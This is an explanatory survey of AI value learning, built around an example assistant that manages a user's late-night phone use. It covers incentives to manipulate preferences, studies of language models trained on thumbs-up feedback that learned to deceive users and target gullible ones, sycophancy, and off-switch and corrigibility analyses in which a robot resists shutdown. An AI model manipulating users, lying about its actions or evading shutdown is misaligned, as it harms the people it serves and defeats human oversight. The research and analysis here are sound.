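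The confusion people feel when intuition and reasoning disagree is a safeguard against bad judgement. If someone's theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong should make them doubt the theory. But the safeguard fails when intuition and reasoning are wrong in the same direction, or when someone trusts one enough to override the other. Cults already defeat it, and Dai expects stronger optimisation to do so more often. Gut feelings are also little help when, for example, a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures who seem sentient, and both shutting it down and leaving it running could be terrible mistakes.

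Another commenter asked how a value system could be wrong by its own standards. This commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that any later change of mind would be a change in beliefs. Dai answered that a value someone learned in familiar situations, or can justify in depth, is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Dai compared random extrapolation to the cosmic ray.

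Dai's other answer is that people apply their values to a mental model of the world, and that model can be wrong. This is more convincing because it needs no outside standard. For example, some ineffective charities may exploit the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does. The donors still want to help, and would want to know that their estimate was wrong.

The same commenter suggested that an aligned system would share people's wish not to have their values corrupted, and so would take care. Dai replied that the system may face choices it can't make without knowing what someone wants, while any way of asking might influence the answer. It has to be cautious enough not to change the person by accident, but not so cautious that it can hardly act. If Maya can't switch off the generated videos and wishes she could, she is failing by her own standards. But if the videos also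 remove that wish, only the earlier Maya objects, and someone has to decide whether her objection still counts.

### How a learner can gain by changing the person

An assistant that is uncertain about someone's values can have an incentive to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a simple model in which the assistant can either leave a person alone or override her, by anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery. If it leaves her alone, she pursues her reward function perfectly. If it overrides her, she perfectly pursues a different one that the assistant chooses.

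A policy describes what someone does in every situation, including after an override. Two explanations of the overridden behaviour therefore fit equally well. The override may have broken the link between her behaviour and her values, which haven't changed. Or she may be rational throughout, so that whatever she pursues after the override is what she wants in that situation. If the second explanation has probability ε, the expected value of overriding her is

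$$\varepsilon\, V_{\text{new}} + (1-\varepsilon)\, V_{\text{old}}$$

where V_new is the value of the result by the new reward function and V_old is its value by the original one.

Suppose that leaving Maya alone is worth 10. The assistant could instead condition her to crave a chime that it can play all day. She would still sleep, work and see her friends, so by her original values the result is worth 9.5. If the craving counts as what she wants, the result is worth 100, because the chime is easy to provide. If the assistant gives that second valuation a probability of ε = 0.01, conditioning her is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. The assistant would therefore condition her while being 99% sure that this made her worse off. Any ε above about 0.0055 would lead to the same choice.

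Observing Maya more won't reduce ε. The assistant also chooses the new reward function, so it will look for one that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old one. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability.

Capping the scores would help in this example. If nothing could be worth more than 10, overriding Maya would be worth at most 9.505. But the example assumes that she already pursues her goals perfectly. If her mistakes mean that leaving her alone is worth only 8, the assistant could gain 2 by making her pursue her original goals perfectly, even if it had no doubt about what those goals were.

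Armstrong and Mindermann define an action as overriding someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret by that function. This distinguishes an informative advertisement from a manipulative one. But the definition has no neutral baseline, so failing to make an imperfect person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which Maya would presumably appeal to if she refused the treatment.

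### Knowing someone's biases

Knowing where someone's judgement fails makes it easier to change or exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a video service whose users scored 10 − 100Δ_R² for watching a video, where Δ_R is the video's distance from their preferences, and 0 for doing something else. Users scored about −2.4 with a service that had full information about them and was designed to maximise finished videos, and about +3 with one that always picked the video they would like best.

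Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a service given only users' preferences at the start and one given only their weaknesses. The two were equally good at getting people to finish videos, but the first had to begin by offering something people liked, while the second could rely on tricks alone, which left its users worse off. They conclude from this that knowledge of biases is more dangerous than knowledge of preferences. They recommend that AI systems learn values directly, rather than learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. Most methods that use a model of mistakes learn the biases first or learn both together.

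The advantage of withholding this knowledge didn't last, because each service learned what it was missing from the videos that users finished. All the services that maximised finished videos moved towards −2.4. The simulation is therefore better evidence for giving a system the right goal than for withholding knowledge from it. But Gorman and Armstrong are partly concerned with systems whose designers are still correcting the goal, and a delay could be useful there.

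### Which version of the person counts

Most value learning assumes that a person has one reward function that stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change that state. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice would end up content, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

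In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Over three steps the ratings add up to 100, so a system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment will convert him. Before he is converted, Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he would come to like it, but afterwards he wants it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no policy is best by both sets of values.

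Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Suppose the system gets Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then loves. Many people would side with the later Bob here, even though the numbers could be identical to those in the first example, where the original Bob may seem obviously right.

A third character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will come to hate being a poet. An assistant that serves only his original ambition would still keep him writing, even though each step is worth −10 by his new values.

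Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that an AI system could follow when people change:

| Standard | What it permits | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: people judge each moment by their values at that moment | Changing people so that they are easier to please | It converts Bob |
| Final reward: people judge everything by the values they end up with | Any influence that they approve of afterwards | Earlier objections count for nothing |
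| Initial reward: people judge everything by the values they start with | Keeping their values fixed, or changing them if this serves the original ones | It preserves early mistakes and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts: the values people would have had without the system decide | Influence that those values favour | It gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone |
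| Constrained real-time reward: as in the first row, but the system must not alter how people's values develop | Help that leaves this development unchanged | It often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward: only the current step counts | Influence that pays off immediately | It allows clickbait and rules out useful long-term plans |
| Privileged reward: one set of values counts as correct | Whatever those values favour | Somebody has to choose them |
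| Unambiguous desirability: every set of values the person could come to have gets a veto | Only policies that all of them rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing | One dissenting set can rule out all help |

Suppose Maya's assistant could gradually talk her out of caring about sleep. The real-time standard would permit this if she then enjoyed her evenings more, and the final standard would permit it if she was glad afterwards. The initial standard would probably forbid it. But the initial standard would also have the assistant keep sending Maya to bed if she later decided, after careful thought and without prompting, that her solitary hour was worth being tired for.

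Shorter planning horizons don't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because the loss comes before any gain. But it will choose clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The last standard in the table is the safest, but in Bob's case it permits only doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always meets this standard, so a system following it would often be useless. Carroll and colleagues recognise this problem, and suggest that if doing nothing is the only option that meets the standard, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose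 values count.

### Language models trained on user approval

Training a chatbot on people's ratings comes close to the final-reward standard, because people rate a response after it has affected them. To test where this could lead, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with ordinary safety training, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models.

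Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had gone through. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views.

Assuming that everyone rewards bad advice is unrealistic in the therapy setting, so the researchers made only some users easy to influence and varied their share. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage harmful behaviour with them, while treating everyone else appropriately. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

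Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed no change. When 2% of users were easy to influence, the scores were the same as before training.

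The model's written reasoning wasn't a safeguard either. In it, the model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading the user's situation to make the justification fit.

No real users took part, and the researchers describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The models were small, though training had similar effects on a larger one with 27 billion parameters. The study shows how approval can reward manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often deployed chatbots manipulate people.

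Later evidence from real users supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that users had rated and found that the ones with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies.

The origin of sycophancy is also uncertain. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether training on feedback causes it. One study found sycophancy in models that had not yet had such training, but a later check on OpenAI's models did not. The paper also reports that 11 models sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts, whichever side the user took, and that datasets of human preferences reward this kind of sycophancy. Training on approval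 is therefore unlikely to fix sycophancy, even if it isn't the original cause, and a thumbs-up from Maya at half past midnight shows only what she approves of at that hour.

### Change, noise and learning

People's answers also shift when no AI system is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the details in a different order. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

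On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. At 20%, they were about as inconsistent as the raters who compared the same AI outputs twice.

Random noise alone should make two answers disagree as often a day apart as a week apart. To test for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and measured how closely that person's models agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests some real change as well as noise.

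The 147 people whose answers and models of their choices were most stable relied more and more on whichever factor mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case an AI system should ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what they thought, in which case it should follow their later answers. Another 153 people had unstable answers and kept changing how much weight they gave to each factor. Personalised models of their choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher than those for the stable group, and in three of four tests the errors increased with time since training.

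Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's judgement changed, and recommend also collecting people's reasons. This would help, but people are often less reliable about their reasons than about their choices. The study also provides little evidence about how moral views change over years, or among doctors, because its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a short period.

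Sometimes a person's choices change because they are discovering what they already like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who sees what such a person does but not how much they enjoy it. The person's total loss from poor choices over T rounds is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. The observer can assume that the person's most recent choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who follows this rule loses at most 1 + f(T) in total.

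Suppose Maya is trying out ways to wind down, and her total loss over T evenings is at most f(T), the square root of T. Over 100 evenings she loses at most 10, and an assistant that always repeats her previous choice loses at most 11, or 0.11 per evening. But if she takes a bath every evening, the assistant can't tell whether she loves baths and dislikes everything else, or likes everything equally.

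If Maya's choices have Boltzmann noise and her estimates of what she likes become accurate quickly enough, the assistant can count how often she picks each option and convert the frequencies into rewards. Her early experiments distort the counts but make up a shrinking share of the total. If her total error grows no faster than the square root of T, the assistant's average error also shrinks towards zero.

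These theorems were not tested on people, and they assume that the true reward function never changes. If the assistant kept recommending baths until Maya came to love them, her record could look the same as if she had discovered a liking she always had, with variety at first and then baths every night. An assistant that relied on the theorem would treat the effect of its own recommendations as evidence of what she had wanted all along.

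### Which changes are legitimate

Some changes of mind seem legitimate even though they follow an extreme experience. The writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, but he quickly changed his mind when he voluntarily underwent it. He already knew it was unpleasant, but experiencing it taught him something that descriptions hadn't. If we trusted only the judgements people make in familiar conditions, we would go by his first opinion.

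Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, as when public health campaigns reduce the desire to smoke. They therefore propose limits on how an AI system may change people. One is *inner coherence*, which limits the conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. Another is *reflective endorsement*, which limits how much the person, judging by the preferences they end up with, would object to the whole course of events.

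Manipulation could satisfy both conditions. If the assistant persuades Maya that sleep doesn't matter, she has one fewer conflict, and she may look back on the change with approval. Judging events by her final preferences has the same weakness as the final-reward standard. Preventing manipulation therefore depends mostly on the other conditions that Kanwal and Tran propose, especially that changes should be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation. Applying those conditions requires a test for manipulation, which Dai thought defenders lacked.

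A more promising approach is to ask people how they are willing to change. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express preferences about moving from one set of values to another, and suggest adding such preferences. Maya might be happy to lose interest in her feed because she had started reading novels, but not because the assistant had secretly made the feed duller. She can say so without knowing whether she will end up preferring novels. Similarly, Hitchens agreed to an experience without agreeing in advance to the opinion he would form.

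This respects Maya's present judgement without holding her to her present values, but it works best for changes that she can see coming. Many small recommendations could change her as much as a single major experience, and she might have accepted each of them if the assistant had asked. To judge that change, she would need to know the recommendations' combined effect, which the assistant may be able to predict much better than she can.

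## Acting on inferred values that may be wrong

Maya's assistant can't be sure of her values, however carefully it has inferred them. At midnight it still has to choose whether to block her phone, leave it alone or ask her what she wants.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the simplest form of what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and treats the person's actions as evidence about which one is right. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to have coffee ready for them, without wanting coffee itself.

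The robot's score depends on the person's real reward function, so the robot gains by learning about it and the person gains by teaching. Suppose someone values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. They can make two items, and afterwards the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If they considered only the value of their own two items, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot can infer that they hardly care which they get and make 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching.

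### When to ask

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that Maya wants her phone blocked at midnight. Blocking it gains 2 if the assistant is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, and doing nothing scores 0. Asking her loses 0.5 for the interruption, and the assistant then does what she says.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Block the phone at once | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.20 |
| Ask, if her answers are right 90% of the time | 0.63 × 2 − 0.03 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.64 |
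| Ask, if her answers are right 60% of the time | 0.42 × 2 − 0.12 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.14 |

In the third row, 0.63 is the chance that she wants the block and says so, and 0.03 is the chance that she doesn't want it but says she does. Asking first is better than blocking without asking only if her answers are right more than 73% of the time.

An assistant that believes Maya's answers are 90% accurate when they are only 60% accurate will therefore ask when it shouldn't. It will also trust her answer too much. If she tells it to block the phone, it becomes 95% sure that she wants to be kept off the feed, when it should be 78% sure. Suppose it could also delete her account, which gains 3 if she wants to be kept off the feed and loses 12 if she doesn't. At 95%, deletion looks better than blocking, with an expected value of 2.3 against 1.7. At the correct 78%, blocking is better, with an expected value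 of 0.7 against −0.3 for deletion.

Some models of assistance assume this problem doesn't arise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, treats the typical size of the person's errors as common knowledge. Maya's assistant would have to estimate that size, and people's accuracy varies with the question.

### When to defer

An AI system can also announce what it plans to do and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person's decision. If the person always allows plans that are good for them and stops those that are bad, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the plan might be either good or bad. If Maya always decided correctly and asking her had no downside,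 letting her decide would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, against 0.2 for blocking the phone at once.

People make mistakes, so the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. If its belief about the plan's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\, P(\text{overruled})$$

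where π is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on how good the plan is. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled its best guess at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with safe driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

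By the same reasoning, the assistant has less reason to defer as evidence accumulates. Once Maya's assistant is 97% sure that she wants the block, blocking at once is worth 1.82. Asking her and following her answer is worth only 1.73, even if there is no penalty for asking and her answers are 90% accurate. If she objected, the assistant would still be 78% sure that she wanted the block, and would go ahead. That is reasonable if the 97% is justified, but very bad if it comes from a faulty model of her.

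Designers can't solve this by making the system more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. They also assume the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

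Deferring can also be a mistake when the AI and the person each know something the other doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is installed. Compatible code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system loses 1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5. If the assistant always lets the user decide, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and defers only when it has new code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

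### When the model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences from the orders and acts on those. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is right, the inferring robot does better. It also becomes less obedient over time, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

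If the model is wrong, the effect depends on the type of error. In simulations, a robot that considered irrelevant features of each action was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot that was missing features the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. An incorrect noise level did not harm a robot that acted on the best-fitting preferences, because it changed only their scale, but it could mislead a robot that combined the orders with prior beliefs, as Maya's assistant does.

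Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. Suppose Maya asks her assistant to block the feed but let the phone ring all night, so that her sister can reach her. An assistant that considers only sleep and scrolling, and assumes that more sleep is better, can't explain this order. It should obey her and look for the missing feature.

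Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such checks still depend on too much of the system working correctly. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus, so the system prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It then ignores an instruction to shut down, because the instruction only gives it information about θ and it treats the formula as certain. In 5% of cases, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. They gain at most 2 in the other cases, so on average they lose whatever orders they give.

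Carey also describes an error that the obedience check would miss. Suppose Maya's assistant records "block the feed" and "block the whole phone" as the same action. Maya blocks the feed every night, and the assistant correctly predicts "block" each time. When it takes over, it blocks the whole phone, so her sister can't reach her.

Forcing the system to obey shutdown instructions fixes Carey's first example, but only until the system finds a way to avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a system with no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes something similar, with separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that safety limits the system's options before the task reward counts. For Maya, this could mean a fixed rule that she can always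 unlock her phone, perhaps after a delay she has chosen. The rule would sometimes let her lapse, but it would work even if everything the assistant had inferred about her was wrong.

### Assistance-game systems since 2025

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about a quarter of the house and reduced the number of actions the builder needed from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced it only to 241.

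In a study with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human builder. A pure imitator predicted people's actions best, but it completed only 41% of a house in ten minutes, while real people completed 80%. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted slightly less well but completed 75%, and models of this kind seemed to produce the best assistants. The players could see a blueprint of the house throughout, so the study tested whether the assistant could infer a goal that people already knew, whereas Maya has no blueprint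 for what she wants.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models the calculation about asking Maya. Its system, REVOIR, writes several guesses about what the user wants and weights each one. It then simulates how the user would answer a question and how much better it could act afterwards, and it asks only if the expected improvement justifies asking. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, even when the answers would have helped.

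REVOIR also asked less when users could correct its mistakes afterwards, which makes sense for many tasks. If Maya could lift a mistaken block with one tap, so that the mistake had a value of −1 instead of −4, blocking at once would be worth 1.1 and the assistant would not need to ask. But if she also lifts the block on 80% of the nights when she does want it, and gains nothing from it on those nights, blocking is worth −0.02. An assistant that treats every correction as her considered view will also conclude that she never wanted the block.

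Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated user that differed from the assistant's own model of the user, which is a fairer test than giving it the right model. Both were still language models, and they describe testing with real users as an important next step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated interactions, but it specifies how both the human and the assistant should learn, and Maya is unlikely to follow the part meant for her.

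A person's ability to correct a robot also depends on how the robot interprets their actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One goal needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot gives this goal a probability of only 20%. If the person places a block at the side, ordinary inference raises the probability to only 33%, because this move also fits the other goal. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot still completes the wrong shape. A robot that expects people to signal their goals would respond correctly to a block at the side. It would infer that someone who wanted the other shape would have started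 on top, and put its own block at the side too.

Interpreting behaviour as a message is risky if the person isn't signalling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that looking for lessons in ordinary behaviour gives worse results than taking a teacher's behaviour literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot responds more to the person, whether or not its model of them is accurate. A sensible compromise for Maya's assistant is to treat a spoken request as a message and her scrolling as a habit, since she doesn't scroll to tell it anything.

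Another approach is to help people without inferring their goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the programmer. That suits repetitive code, but Maya's most predictable action at midnight is watching the next video, so an assistant that completed predictable actions would play it for her.

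In an interview with Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He said that simply building current systems as assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because existing methods couldn't keep track of enough uncertainty. Language models have since made it much easier to generate candidate goals, but a system that weighs a few written guesses can still miss the right goal.

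### Testing a value-learning result

Before an assistant acts on what it has inferred about Maya, its developers can put the result through five tests.

| Test | What passing shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recover planted values from simulated biased people | The method works on people like the simulated ones | Real people may make other mistakes |
| Predict choices in a new kind of situation | The model has learned something that carries over | It may confuse values with mistakes |
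| Compare behaviour with what the person says | Two kinds of evidence agree | The same distortion may affect both |
| Vary the model of mistakes | The conclusion doesn't depend on one account of the person's errors | Every account may be wrong |
| Ask for endorsement later | The person accepts the result after living with it | The system may have produced the approval |

**Planted values.** Developers choose the simulated people's rewards, so they can check whether the method infers them correctly. Some of the simulated people should make mistakes that differ from those the method assumes, or the test will catch little beyond software errors. In Maya's case, half the simulated people could prefer sleep but give in to temptation, and half could prefer scrolling but feel guilty about it. If both groups make the same choices, the method will do no better than chance at telling them apart, and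 the developers will know they need other evidence. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) plants values by removing details from requests, then scores an assistant by how many of those details its final output satisfies. This tests whether the assistant asks good questions, but the simulated user always knows the answers.

**New situations.** Developers should test the model on a whole kind of situation left out of its training data, such as weekends without phone reception, because predicting a few more ordinary midnights is too easy. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model has inferred the right values. The assistant that confused the two kinds of block predicted every choice, and so would a model that reversed both Maya's wants and her planner.

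If Maya's choices and statements both favour sleep, together they are better evidence of what she values than either alone, unless guilt explains both. Her ratings of each day would be more independent evidence if she made them without checking when she went to bed. If her choices and statements disagree, the developers should find out why before averaging them.

**Other models of mistakes.** This test matters most for Maya, because the three accounts below predict the same choices at midnight and a day ahead. The last column shows the effect of locking her phone on a night when she would have scrolled.

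| Account of Maya | Effect of locking the phone |
|---|---|
| Cuts delayed rewards to a third | +1.95 |
| Cuts delayed rewards to a half | +1.30 |
| Has no present bias, but feels guilty about refusing the lock | −1.39 |

The conclusion that locking the phone helps her still holds if her present bias is stronger or weaker than assumed, but not if guilt replaces present bias as the explanation for her behavior. In all three accounts, the hour with the feed after dinner, at 80% of its midnight value, is better for her than either scrolling at midnight or sleep alone, as long as sleep is worth more than about 0.35 to her. Before the assistant locks the phone, it should find evidence against the guilt account.

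**Later endorsement.** Maya should try the arrangement for some weeks and then say, at different times of day, whether she wants to keep it. Her approval is weaker evidence if she would probably have approved of the wrong arrangement too. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the lock is right for her. If she would approve 90% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, her approval raises the probability to 88%. But if the assistant spends those weeks persuading her, she might approve 85% of the time even when the lock is wrong, and then her approval raises the probability only to 71%.

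Developers can estimate that second figure by giving some users the opposite arrangement, with the same amount of encouragement, and asking them the same question. If those users approve just as often, the approval comes from the encouragement or from habit, and is almost no evidence of which arrangement suits them.
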